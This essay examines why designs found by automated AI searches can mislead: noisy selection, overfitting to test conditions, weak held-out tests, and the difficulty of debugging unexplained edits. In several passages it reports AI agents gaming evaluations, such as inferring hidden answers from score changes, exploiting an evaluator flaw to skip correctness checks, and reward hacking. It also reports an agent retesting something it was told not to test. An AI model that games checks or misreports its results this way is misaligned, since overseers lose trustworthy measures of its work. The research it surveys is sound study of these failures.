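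To someone who saw only the winner's score, a change that does nothing would therefore look like a one-in-a-thousand result. The expected lead grows slowly with the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives it as 1.03*σ* for four candidates and 1.77*σ* for 16. Going from 16 to 700 candidates less than doubles it. Since the lead is proportional to *σ*, making the evaluator less noisy reduces it more than shortening the search does.

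Most searches include some changes that really help. If the real effects also follow a normal curve, with standard deviation *τ*, then the share of the winner's lead that one should expect to be real is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

When the real differences between candidates are as large as the noise in their scores, half of the winner's measured lead comes from noise. Hu and Tang checked a model of this kind on loops in which small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. They also scored the candidates on 600 questions not used for selection. When a selection used 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the task and the language model. In a study with preregistered hypotheses, a loop's final score overstated the true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

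Autoresearch uses the same keep-if-better rule, although an instruction is not a network design. The 20 edits from Karpathy's two-day run together made a larger model train faster, so luck can't explain all of them. It could explain some, but the combined result doesn't show which.

Gideoni and colleagues found that noise almost entirely determined the outcome of some searches for *agent scaffolds*, programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers to solve a problem. The searches used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. They evaluated each scaffold three times on the 2024 questions and picked the one with the best result. On the 2025 questions, every winning scaffold lost more than 10% in accuracy. The new questions were probably harder, but a hand-designed majority vote, which asks the model the same question several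 times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5%.

The researchers then scored each winning scaffold ten more times. Accuracy on the old questions was lower than the scores recorded during the searches. ShinkaEvolve also no longer appeared worse than random sampling, since its scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating the random-sampling scaffold in a single run. The majority vote, which none of the searches had produced, did better than all of the winning scaffolds.

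Gideoni and colleagues fixed the problem without needing to understand any scaffold. They repeated the random search with a two-stage evaluator, which scores every candidate quickly and then tests the promising ones more thoroughly. With this evaluator and a better way of comparing scores, random sampling found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Gains that hold only under the test conditions

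Repeating a measurement helps against noise but does nothing about errors that recur each time. A fuller version of the earlier formula is

*ŝ*(*d*) = *q*(*d*) + *b*(*d*) + *ε*,

where *b*(*d*) is the part of the score that a design owes to the evaluator's particular data, hardware or time limit. Averaging over *r* runs divides the spread of *ε* by √*r* and leaves *b* untouched. A search that maximizes *ŝ* will take an improvement in *b* as gladly as one in *q*, and its log will record both as progress.

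The alignment agents are a good case for judging how large *b* can be, because the researchers tried hard to find out. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and about $18,000. Both scores come from data that the models did not train on. But the agents could submit predictions without limit, so Wen and colleagues concede that the test set was essentially a validation set, which a search uses to choose among its candidates.

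No one could have predicted from the chat scores alone how the two methods that the researchers moved to mathematics and coding would perform there. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Its coding score was half its chat score but still twice what the human-tuned methods scored. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the strong model worse on coding.

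A test at a larger scale went less well. The researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post it was a different one, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, so the 0.97 method remains untested at that scale. The method estimates how often the weak teacher errs on different kinds of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine each of the teacher's labels with the strong model's own first guess. On the new data, the first guesses carried too little information to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues blame the crude way they asked for those guesses and think a better one might work. They also conclude from the test that the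 agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the data and models where the agents found them, though one attempt with one method is limited evidence.

The agents sometimes exploited shortcuts rather than real methods. They found patterns in the datasets that gave answers away, built each generation of models from the luckiest random seed of the last, and inferred hidden answers from changes in the server's score. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them, but when they patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts.

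The code sometimes shows that a design depends on its test conditions. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) gave three leading language models tasks that included speeding up *kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of machine learning on a graphics chip. The search kept a new kernel if it ran faster on a few visible settings. Gallego then ran each winner once on a setting the search had never measured. Of the 53 winners that were at least 5% faster on the visible settings, 37 also passed on the hidden one and 16 did not.

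In one failure, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for problems with degree 2. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the visible settings, which all had degree 2. The hidden setting had degree 3, so it took the neglected general path and ran at 0.90 times the original speed. Anyone can find the line that checks for degree 2, but a reader has to know which degrees the evaluator used to see that the line is a problem.

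A much worse slowdown came from a kernel with no such line. The same model rewrote a shared subroutine to use small lookup tables. In the visible mode, the program contains three copies of the subroutine per thread and ran 2.10 times as fast as before. In the hidden mode, it contains 15 copies, which overflow the chip's fastest storage, and it ran at about a third of the original speed. The hidden mode does not appear anywhere in the model's ten rounds of written reasoning. Gallego's 30% failure rate is rough because it comes from one chip and a single run per task and model, but the slow kernel is still a clear example of a dependence that a careful reader of the code would miss.

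Similar problems can arise in other fields. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) warns that an evolutionary search can overfit its models of the radio channel and the target hardware. Some AI-found heuristics for packing items into bins are specialized for one distribution of item sizes.

### A circuit that used its surroundings

The classic case predates all of these systems. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a chip with cells and connections that software can reconfigure. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), the circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. This would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but the circuit had no clock. It had 100 cells in a corner of the chip, each of which reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000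 times too fast for the job.

A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and which neighbors it took input from. The algorithm loaded each string in a population of 50 onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the string by the difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. The best strings had the most offspring. After two or three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as the tone changed.

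Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by forcing cells to a constant value and checking whether it still performed. He found that only 32 cells affected performance. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, so a circuit diagram would make them look unnecessary, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed their values. He guessed that they influenced their neighbors through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

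The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had gone through during the search, but the output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. Moving the best circuit to another corner of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. But another member of the final population was almost perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

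The 1,800 bits do not specify a temperature or a particular patch of silicon. Thompson had not instructed the algorithm to avoid relying on them, and they stayed nearly constant while it ran, so a design that relied on them scored no worse. In effect, the evaluator included the whole laboratory bench. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a more striking experiment from the same field, in which a network of transistors came to use radio waves from a nearby PC.

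FPGA chips of the same model are not identical. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model in the same room. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%, which would affect a circuit that relies on exact timing.

Software isolates a neural network from most of this physical variety, so an AI-found architecture is unlikely to depend on physical conditions such as the weather. But it may well depend on the chip's speed, as autoresearch edits do when they help by fitting more training into five minutes.

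### Held-out tests and what gets past them

People found nearly all of these dependences without explaining the design. Thompson used a light bulb, Gallego tried one more setting, and Gideoni and colleagues ran the same scaffolds a few more times. A critic could therefore reply that an unexplained design is no great worry, as long as researchers vary the conditions during the search, hold some tests back until the end, and trust only the scores on those tests.

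This is a good reply, and people who run such searches give similar advice. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used AI-driven search on ten problems in computer systems, such as balancing the load across graphics chips. They found the solutions easy to read, but still concluded that solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators" and that searches need diverse test sets. Thompson planned to evolve his next circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a design couldn't succeed by relying on one chip. According to Whitley and colleagues, he built such a rig and called it the Evolvatron.

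A little mathematics shows why tests kept back until the end are so valuable. Suppose a search ends with *N* finished designs, and somebody scores each on *m* independent test cases that the search never used. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence no design's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

√( (ln *N* + ln 20) / 2*m* ).

*Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) observes that, for a result of this type, only the number of designs that reach the final test matters, not the number the search proposed.

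Scores from the search's own test cases carry a much weaker guarantee, because each result influences the next proposal. Gallego derives a bound for a search that learns only whether each candidate beat the current best. After *k* rounds, the bound uses (*k* + 1) ln 2 instead of ln *N*. This term is 486 for 700 rounds, compared with 3.0 for 20 finalists, so the search would need about 80 times as many test cases for the same guarantee. This is a worst case, and most searches won't overfit that badly. But in Gallego's set-up, with ten rounds and three visible settings, the margin of error is wider than the whole range of possible scores.

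The size of the final test also matters. Hu and Tang removed the average bias in their loops by scoring the first and last instruction on 64 fresh questions, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. An error that large would hide a gain of 3%, like the one from the overnight autoresearch run, although bits per byte on a large text is a much steadier measure than accuracy on 64 questions.

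Held-out tests can also fail when the hidden setting is disclosed. Three of the 12 task descriptions in one of Gallego's suites mentioned the held-out setting by mistake, and in four cases a model wrote a special code path for it and passed. When he removed the disclosure from one of these tasks and ran the search again, the winning kernel's speed on the held-out setting fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. A model can also guess a standard setting from general knowledge, so Gallego recommends settings that nobody would guess. Some winners failed on his held-out grid sizes only because the sizes were not powers of two.

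A hidden test can also share the flaw of the visible one. In the alignment experiment, the mathematics and coding datasets each had a separate test set with a different mix of problems, intended to expose methods that had merely fitted the training data. Methods that exploited patterns in the datasets still did well, because the test sets contained the same patterns. In mathematics, for instance, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. A method that uses this fact gets answers right on new problems, but it doesn't solve the researchers' problem of how to learn from a weak teacher. Accuracy scores on such data would not reveal this, so somebody had to look at what the method did. Tests on other kinds of data would help, and Wen and colleagues suggest using several datasets during the search and new ones after it, but people can only vary the conditions they think of. Thompson's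 list of chips, temperatures and voltages came from an engineer who already had some idea of what a circuit might rely on.

When a design fails a held-out test, the score alone may not show whether anything is wrong with it. Two of Gallego's 16 failures were harmless. Both kernels were real improvements, but on the hidden setting the original kernel already ran close to the limit of the chip's memory, so no kernel could go much faster. He could tell these two from the other 14 only by examining how each worked.

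None of these tests shows whether the search space excludes better solutions. The bound of 0.3521 in the uncertainty inequality was correct and would have passed every check, but a function that gives a bound of 0.3482 lay outside the set of functions the search could write down. An agent might propose a larger set, but only if it were allowed to change the formulation, which people usually keep fixed so that scores remain comparable.

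## Finding the fault when an AI-found design fails

Suppose the engineer who inherited the nanochat model with the agent's 20 changes trains it on a new dataset. The loss falls normally for three minutes and then shoots up. The original design trains on the same data without trouble. To fix the new one, the engineer has to reproduce the failure, find which part of the system causes it, explain why, and repair it. A design rationale would save work at each step. Measurements can replace much of the rationale, and how much work this takes depends mostly on how long a training run lasts.

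### Reproducing the result

A single spike in the loss may come from an unlucky random seed or a bad chip, so the engineer starts by running the design again. A good rationale lists the data, hardware and library versions on which the design worked, and how much its score usually varies. Without one, the engineer has to measure the variation, for example by training the old and new designs with three seeds each, which takes half an hour at five minutes a run.

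Sometimes a successful result can't be reproduced. For *Whither AutoML*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people who used AutoML tools at work, from novices to machine learning researchers. Each interview took about an hour and focused on one task. Three members of the team then coded the transcripts independently and met weekly to agree on the themes.

One participant, a data scientist at a small healthcare company, used a cloud provider's tool to identify objects in videos. The tool reported 94% accuracy, but the participant's team got far lower accuracy when they tried the model themselves. They spent a couple of hours opening up the model and working out its structure, which came from a research paper. The participant gave up on AutoML and went back to building models by hand. The tool may have tested on easier data, or prepared the videos in a way the team didn't repeat.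 Someone who can't see inside the tool can't easily tell which explanation is right.

Six participants learned from inspecting their tools' search histories while checking predictions. They picked up new modeling techniques, unfamiliar architectures and a sense of how much computing different models need. Another participant liked being able to leave the whole history to a successor. The researchers recruited nine of the 16 participants through personal connections, and the tools are older than today's coding agents, so the study can't show how common either experience is now. Still, a list of attempts seems to help people even when nobody recorded the reasons for them.

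### Design, data, run or weights

Once the failure repeats, the engineer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the same design trains well on the old data, the new data may be at fault. If it trains well on another machine or with an older library, the fault probably lies in the run (the hardware and software used for training). If restarting from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) fixes the problem, the weights may have drifted into a bad state.

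Faults in the run are common. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of using Karpathy's loop on Amazon's book recommendations. In the more expensive of the two systems, 18% of experiments failed for reasons such as running out of memory. In the cheaper one, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluator couldn't process a larger batch within its ten-minute limit.

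The evaluator can also make a bad design waste more time. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) describes an AI-written kernel that went into an infinite loop and blocked a worker process for 14 hours, because the evaluator ran in the same process and couldn't interrupt it. The researchers now run every candidate in a separate process and kill it after 240 seconds.

The weights can go wrong under a design whose code never changes. *MSign* (2026) traces sudden failures in language model training to a collapse in the *stable rank* of the weight matrices:

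stable rank of *W* = (sum of the squared singular values of *W*) / (largest squared singular value of *W*).

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along different directions, so a stable rank near 1 means that one direction dominates. If the dominant directions of successive layers also line up, the gradient can grow at every layer. Growth by a factor of 1.2 per layer, for example, multiplies the gradient by more than 6,000 over 48 layers. The fault is in the weights, and only measurements during training will find it. The proposed remedy is a change to the design, using an optimizer that periodically evens out the singular values.

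An unexplained design makes it harder to rule out possible causes of a failure. Suppose the engineer knew that 17 of the 20 changes only rearrange the computation to save time, and that the other three alter the optimizer. If the loss shot up, the engineer would suspect those three first. With no reasons recorded, the engineer has to suspect all 20. A wrong reason can be worse than none, because it may lead the engineer to rule out the change that caused the failure.

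### Searching 20 changes for the culprit

The quickest method is *bisection*. If the design has 20 changes, the engineer trains the version with only the first ten. If that version fails, the fault is among those ten; otherwise it is among the last ten. Each run halves the number of changes that could be at fault, so five runs are always enough. The alternative is ablation, in which the engineer removes each change from the final design in turn, then each pair, and in the extreme tries every combination.

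The table gives the time needed to do the runs one after another on one machine or one set of machines. Five minutes is the length of an autoresearch run, and nine hours is the length of the shortest experiment in Amazon's more expensive system.

| Method | Runs | At five minutes a run | At nine hours a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | At most 5 | 25 minutes | About 2 days |
| Remove each change | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 7.5 days |
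| Remove each pair | 190 | About 16 hours | About 10 weeks |
| Try every subset | 1,048,576 | About 10 years | About 1,080 years |

If only three of the 20 changes could be at fault, the engineer could test every subset of them in eight runs, or 40 minutes. A rationale that reliably rules out the other 17 therefore saves a great deal of computing.

Bisection is fast, but one wrong result sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If a run gives the wrong result one time in ten, all five results are right only 59% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs at each step raises this to about 87%, but requires 15 runs instead of five.

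Even perfect verdicts can mislead when changes interact. Suppose the failure involves the fifth and fifteenth changes:

| What makes training fail | What bisection finds | Single removals that cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Change 5 alone | Change 5 | Change 5 |
| Changes 5 and 15 together | Change 15 | Change 5 or change 15 |
| Either change 5 or change 15 | Change 5 | None |

When the failure needs both change 5 and change 15, bisection finds only change 15, because the design worked until that change was added. The engineer may then discard a useful edit and keep change 5, which could cause the same trouble with a later edit. When either change alone is enough to cause the failure, removing one leaves the other in place, so removing any single one of the 20 changes doesn't fix the design, and only one of the 190 possible pairs fixes it when removed.

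Searches can produce changes that depend on each other. Cheng and colleagues followed ShinkaEvolve as it looked for a faster way to spread a language model's work over graphics chips. ShinkaEvolve tried a zigzag pattern that at first didn't help and sometimes made the work less evenly balanced. The pattern helped only after the search had reused it in several stages of the algorithm, so testing it in just one stage would have badly underestimated its benefit.

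Other changes in behavior have no single starting point. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI system rewrote the code of a research agent and kept seven of its rewrites. On 38 test cases, the rate of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for, fell from 55% to 39% partway through and 32% at the end. The results don't show which rewrites were responsible. If a fault developed as gradually as this improvement did, there would be no clear line between good and bad versions for bisection to find.

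### AI-written kernels that failed in use

The largest documented set of failures comes from kernels. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents write kernels for 11 models, including language models and image generators. Each agent produced two sets per model, 110 in all. Every kernel had passed a correctness test and was at least as fast as the human-written one. When the researchers installed the sets in complete models, only 22 sets worked.

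To find the faulty kernel, they looked for a kernel's name in the error message, and if there was none, they bisected the set. Then they dropped that kernel and tried again. In 24 of the 110 cases, they used up their attempts before they had a working model. Of the dropped kernels whose cause of failure was known, 86% had either conflicted with the compiler or crashed on input sizes that the isolated test never produced. About one in nine ran but gave wrong outputs, as when one image model produced only texture.

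The kernels also interfered with each other. Of 71 winning kernels for whole layers, 26 failed once the same agent's smaller kernels replaced the standard components inside them. The researchers worked around these failures without having to explain each one. They froze the smaller kernels and had the agents rewrite the layer kernels on top of them, which produced 80 correct layer kernels, compared with 45 from combining the old ones.

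A kernel is easier to debug than a training recipe because it has a standard version whose output it must match. An engineer can test whether an optimizer computes its formula correctly, but no such test shows whether the formula is good.

Even for kernels, the comparison is only as reliable as the code that runs it. In February 2025, Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for kernels from its automated system, but outside analysts couldn't confirm them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its system had sometimes skipped the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluator. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes how a Twitter user had identified the exploit just by reading the code of some of the kernels.

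### Explaining and repairing the fault

Dropping a part can get a model running again, but an explanation may let the engineer keep the part. In *A-Train*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent about 20 hours per search to speed up entire training programs. On a consumer graphics card, the agent tried to overlap the optimizer's updates with the network's next computation. The overlap was fast in isolation but failed in training. The agent found that the extra memory traffic pushed the card to its power limit, which slowed its matrix multiplications. An engineer could not have learned this from the code alone, and can now expect the overlap to work better on a card with power to spare.

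In another search, the agent reordered two attention calls and found severely corrupted gradients in a program that the evaluator had already accepted. It traced them to a caching bug in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, and fixed the problem. Blaming the newest edit and reverting it would only have hidden the fault again.

People can sometimes repair a design that they mostly don't understand. Chen and colleagues moved a finished program from chips with 80 GB of memory to a card with 32 GB, where it ran out of memory. For each weight, the program stored four 32-bit numbers: the weight, its gradient and two running averages for the optimizer. Together these took about 30.5 GB, which left almost no room. The researchers switched the averages to 16 bits, which cut that total by a quarter. To find this fix, they needed to understand how the program used its memory, but not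 why every other optimization helped. The program then trained 1.94 times as fast as a tuned standard one.

A change to one part of a system can also make a distant setting matter. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that was tuning a training set-up when one trial ran about 38% slower. The agent concluded that an earlier speedup had exposed the time machines spent communicating, which slower computation used to hide. The placement of the model's parts on those machines now affected the speed. A rationale that listed the old assumption, that computation would hide the communication time, would have made this problem foreseeable.

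### What engineers can do with code but not with weights

An unexplained design is usually less of an obstacle to debugging than the weights trained under it. Engineers can compare two versions of a training program line by line, revert one edit, test one function by itself, or pause the program and inspect each value. They can do far less of this with weights. The weight files from two runs differ in nearly every number, and no line in either file corresponds to an edit. Going back to an earlier checkpoint discards everything the network has learned since.

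Some tests of code don't need new training. Srikanth and colleagues' evolved agent contained a rule meant to avoid picking lucky high scores. They replayed the rule over saved runs and found it had never changed a choice. Even so, they say it is unclear which parts of the agent drive its performance and which are leftovers.

AI agents can run the ablations too. With two machines and five-minute runs, an agent could test all 190 pairs overnight. Agents can also correct their own mistaken reasoning. In one of Chen and colleagues' searches, the agent had dismissed a speedup for many rounds because it assumed that Python would add a delay. A control experiment showed that the delay overlapped with other work and added no time. Detailed records help with this. In *ATTUNE*, removing the agent's logs and performance profiles cut its mean gain from 88.0% to 73.4% on one model, though only from 49.4%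 to 47.5% on another.

Agents don't always use what they have already learned. Amazon told its agent that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and that it should not test this again. The agent retested it at least six times, usually reasoning that the context was different. Repeats waste little time when an experiment takes minutes, and Chandran and colleagues find that reverting a bad change is then enough. Their longer experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several chips, so they added a second agent to check the code before each run. When runs take that long, few teams would test every pair of 20 changes, and knowing the reason for even a few of the changes could save weeks.

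## Why AI-found designs are often shorter and more readable than weights

The best reply to worries about design opacity starts with how short the designs are. An engineer who inherits 20 unexplained changes can print them on a few sheets of paper. Most automated searches also return code, and people invented programming languages so that they could read a machine's instructions. A programmer can recognize familiar ideas in an AI-found design, work out what it will do in a new case, and use ordinary debugging tools, which help little with weights. On this view, people could explain a design if they took the time, but explaining weights is still an unsolved scientific problem.

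### Comparing the sizes

Suppose a search finds a new update rule for an optimizer, and the code takes up 500 bytes, or about a dozen lines. A fairly small language model has a billion weights, at two bytes each. The ratio is

(10⁹ × 2 bytes) / 500 bytes = 4,000,000.

Reading the weights at one per second without sleeping would take about 32 years, while reading the rule takes a minute or two. Real rules can be even shorter. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) prints Lion, an optimizer found by an automated search at Google, in about 270 characters. If its lines average 40 characters, the whole 630-line file that the autoresearch agent may edit is roughly 25,000 bytes, still 80,000 times smaller than the weights.

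These ratios leave out most of what the rule needs to work. One of Lion's inputs is the gradient, a single word in the code. To compute it, a software library has to determine how the loss depends on every weight in the network, and a compiler has to translate the result for a particular chip. The weights need libraries and hardware too, so leaving these out of both sides is fair, but a reader of the rule still has to trust them.

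The training data is a more serious omission because it is part of the design. In their largest language-model test, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. Even at two bytes per token, the text takes up 40 times as much space as the weights, so nobody will read it all, although anyone can read a page of it.

Length is also only a proxy for readability. The bit string for Thompson's evolved circuit was 1,800 bits (225 bytes) long, shorter than Lion, yet Thompson could only guess how some of the cells affected the output. Comments and descriptive names make a program longer but easier to read. Lion is readable mainly because each of its few symbols stands for something that people in the field already understand.

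Reading a rule also doesn't tell anyone how a network will learn under it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that even a network's designers, who have full access to the learning process, might not understand how it learns. The reply is strong, but it applies only to the design.

### Lion's update rule

The search behind Lion started from a short program implementing AdamW, the standard optimizer for most large networks. Each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one statement, and statements could use any of about 45 mathematical functions. The evaluator trained a small network with each new program, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. Promising programs then had to beat the baseline on tasks 10 times and 100 times larger. The search used about 3,000 chip-days.

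For each weight *θ*, Lion stores one extra number, the *momentum* *m*, which is a running average of past gradients. At step *t* it receives the new gradient *g* and makes three calculations:

1. *c*ₜ = 0.9*m*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1*g*ₜ
2. *θ*ₜ = *θ*ₜ₋₁ − *η*(sign(*c*ₜ) + *λθ*ₜ₋₁)
3. *m*ₜ = 0.99*m*ₜ₋₁ + 0.01*g*ₜ

A positive gradient means raising the weight would raise the loss. The first line mixes the momentum with the latest gradient. The sign function turns the mixture into +1 or −1, so the second line moves every weight by the same amount, the learning rate *η*, in the direction that should lower the loss. The term *λθ*ₜ₋₁ is *weight decay*, which pulls each weight toward zero with strength *λ*. The third line updates the momentum slowly, so it reflects roughly the last 100 steps.

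If a weight has momentum 0.02 and its new gradient is −0.1, then *c* = 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008. This is positive, so Lion lowers the weight by *η*, ignoring weight decay. The new gradient alone would have raised the weight, but the momentum from earlier gradients contributes more to *c*.

A careful reader can get practical advice from these lines. Because every weight moves by the full *η*, Lion's steps are usually larger overall than AdamW's, so it needs a smaller learning rate. The pull toward zero is proportional to *η* times *λ*, so if *η* is divided by ten, *λ* has to be multiplied by ten to keep the pull the same. Chen and colleagues do this for one image model, with *η* = 0.001 and *λ* = 1 for AdamW and *η* = 0.0001 and *λ* = 10 for Lion. The rule also shows that Lion needs less memory, since AdamW stores two extra numbers per weight. In another run of that model, AdamW needed at least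 16 chips and Lion needed eight.

People can modify a rule they can read. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, reports that the abrupt jump of the sign function can stop some models from converging. RLion, a later variant of Lion, fixes this without another search by using the arctangent, which changes smoothly from negative to positive.

### How people pruned the program

The search returned a program of 21 assignments, not those three lines. Eight of the assignments had no effect on the output. One subtracted a variable from itself and stored the result where nothing would use it. Chen and colleagues allowed such statements on purpose, because a mutation changes only one statement at a time and a useless statement can be a step toward a useful combination. By the end of a typical search, about 70% of the statements did nothing.

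| Change to the program | Reason | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| None (the raw program) | | 21 |
| Delete statements that don't affect the output, and tidy the rest | Software can trace which statements the output depends on | 12 |
| Delete a hyperbolic cosine | It sets a value that the next step overwrites before using it | 11 |
| Delete a cap on the gradient and an arcsine | Quality did not drop without them | 9 |
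| Replace a squaring, a square root and a division with the sign function | *m* / √(*m*²) = sign(*m*) | 7 |
| Store one running average where the program stored two variables | The algebra below | 7 |
| Drop a constant that scales the learning rate | Users set the learning rate themselves | 6 |

The algebra for the running average is short. With rounded constants, the program computes *m* = 0.1*g* + 0.9*v* and then a new *v* = −0.1*g* + 1.1*m*. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

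new *v* = 0.01*g* + 0.99*v*,

which is Lion's third line with another letter. The program's actual constant was 1.109, though, and 0.9 × 1.109 is about 0.998. A running average with a factor of 0.99 reflects about 100 steps, while one with 0.998 reflects about 500. The published Lion therefore forgets faster than the program that the search found. This does its users no harm, because Chen and colleagues ran their large tests on the simplified version. But Lion's readability is partly the work of people, and Chen and colleagues list the need for manual simplification among the limits of their method.

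Lion is also a favorable example. Its inventors chose it partly for its simplicity, and their search also produced stranger programs. One of those multiplies the weight decay by the dot product of the weights and the gradient, and takes the sine of the update. Because the search started from AdamW, its results were also likely to contain familiar parts.

A more recent search produced a similar kind of rule. The optimizer in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) combines sign-based updates like Lion's with terms from Adam, AdamW's predecessor. Its two averaging factors are 0.855 and 0.936, so its averages reflect roughly the last 7 and 16 steps, compared with 10 and 1,000 with Adam's usual settings. Anyone who knows that the evaluator used runs of only 500 steps can see from the two factors that the optimizer may suit short runs better than long ones. The paper says that longer training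 needs investigation.

### Known ideas in unfamiliar code

A search that starts from empty programs is a harder test of readability. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole learning algorithms this way, using 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. The operations did not include derivatives, so the search had to construct any gradient itself. Each program had one function to set up its variables, one to predict a label and one to learn from the right answer.

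Evolution produced a two-layer neural network and the code to train it by gradient descent when it was run on artificial data with only the operations that such a network needs. The researchers then gave it a much longer list of operations and small versions of an image classification task. After tuning on full-size images, the best program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network given the same total compute.

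Real and colleagues recognized several known techniques in the winning algorithm. It added noise to its inputs, scaled each gradient to the same length, and made its predictions with the sum of the weights from every training step, which gives the same classifications as their average. They confirmed with ablations that these parts helped.

Recognizing them took a lot of work. Variables in the raw code had names such as s7 and v2, so Real and colleagues had to work out, for example, whether s7 was the learning rate. An evolved program might set s7 to v2 · v2, the dot product of a vector with itself, only because the result happened to be a good learning rate on the search tasks. On new data it might be a bad one, and a user would have no constant to adjust. They had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

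The weight-summing technique was hidden in another way, because its effect depended on the order in which the evaluator called two functions. The program replaced the current weights with the sum at the end of each prediction and restored the current weights at the start of each learning step. The replacement had no effect during training, when the prediction and learning functions alternated, but the sum stayed in place during testing, when the learning function never ran. Someone who read the code without knowing the order of the calls would probably think that the two operations cancelled out.

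To decide which pieces of code deserved an explanation, Real and colleagues looked for patterns that recurred in independent searches. They then removed a pattern from the programs that had it, or inserted it into simpler ones. They also changed the task to see which patterns it produced:

| Change to the task | What the evolved programs did | With the change | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples, not 800 | Added noise inside the network | 8 of 30 searches | 0 of 30 |
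| 10 passes through the data, not 100 | Lowered the learning rate as training went on | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes of image, not two | Computed the learning rate from the average of the weight matrix | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two patterns are standard remedies for too little data and too little time, although one program lowered its learning rate unusually, by repeatedly taking the arctangent. The third is easy to read, but Real and colleagues say they don't know the reason for it. They could still state what they didn't understand in one sentence, which most people can't do with a matrix of weights.

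### A scheduling rule in seven lines

Google uses readable AI-found code at a much larger scale. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the task was to decide which machine in a data center should run each incoming job. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are idle can't take more jobs, so the idle processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a rule that scores each machine. Let *c* be the job's processor needs divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and *m* the same ratio for memory. The score is

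−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the job prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has *c* = *m* = 0.25 and scores −2.5. A machine with 4 cores and 64 GB free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.125 and scores about −4.9, mostly because *c*/*m* is 4. The last two terms penalize a mismatch between what the job needs and what the machine has left. On the second machine, the job would leave only 2 cores to go with 56 GB.

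The formula also favors machines with plenty of room, since a machine that the job would fill exactly scores only −4. This is the opposite of a common packing rule, which puts each item in the tightest space that fits. An engineer can see this preference at once and, if it seems odd, ask whether it suits Google's workloads.

Google adopted the rule across its data centers, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve over "a deep reinforcement learning approach", which would have trained a neural network to make the decisions. They say the code performed better and also had advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment", though they did not measure any of these four. Because the code also performed better, we can't tell from this choice how much efficiency Google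 would have given up for readability. But Google had reason to think carefully about how easy the code would be to maintain, because it runs a critical system.

Developers can also make a search favor readable results. AlphaEvolve users can have a language model grade each program for simplicity, then add the grade to the program's score or discard programs that fail. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves sets of readable rules that imitate a neural network, found that making conciseness a second goal greatly reduced the rule sets' complexity. It adds that concise rule sets may generalize better, sometimes even better than the network they imitate.

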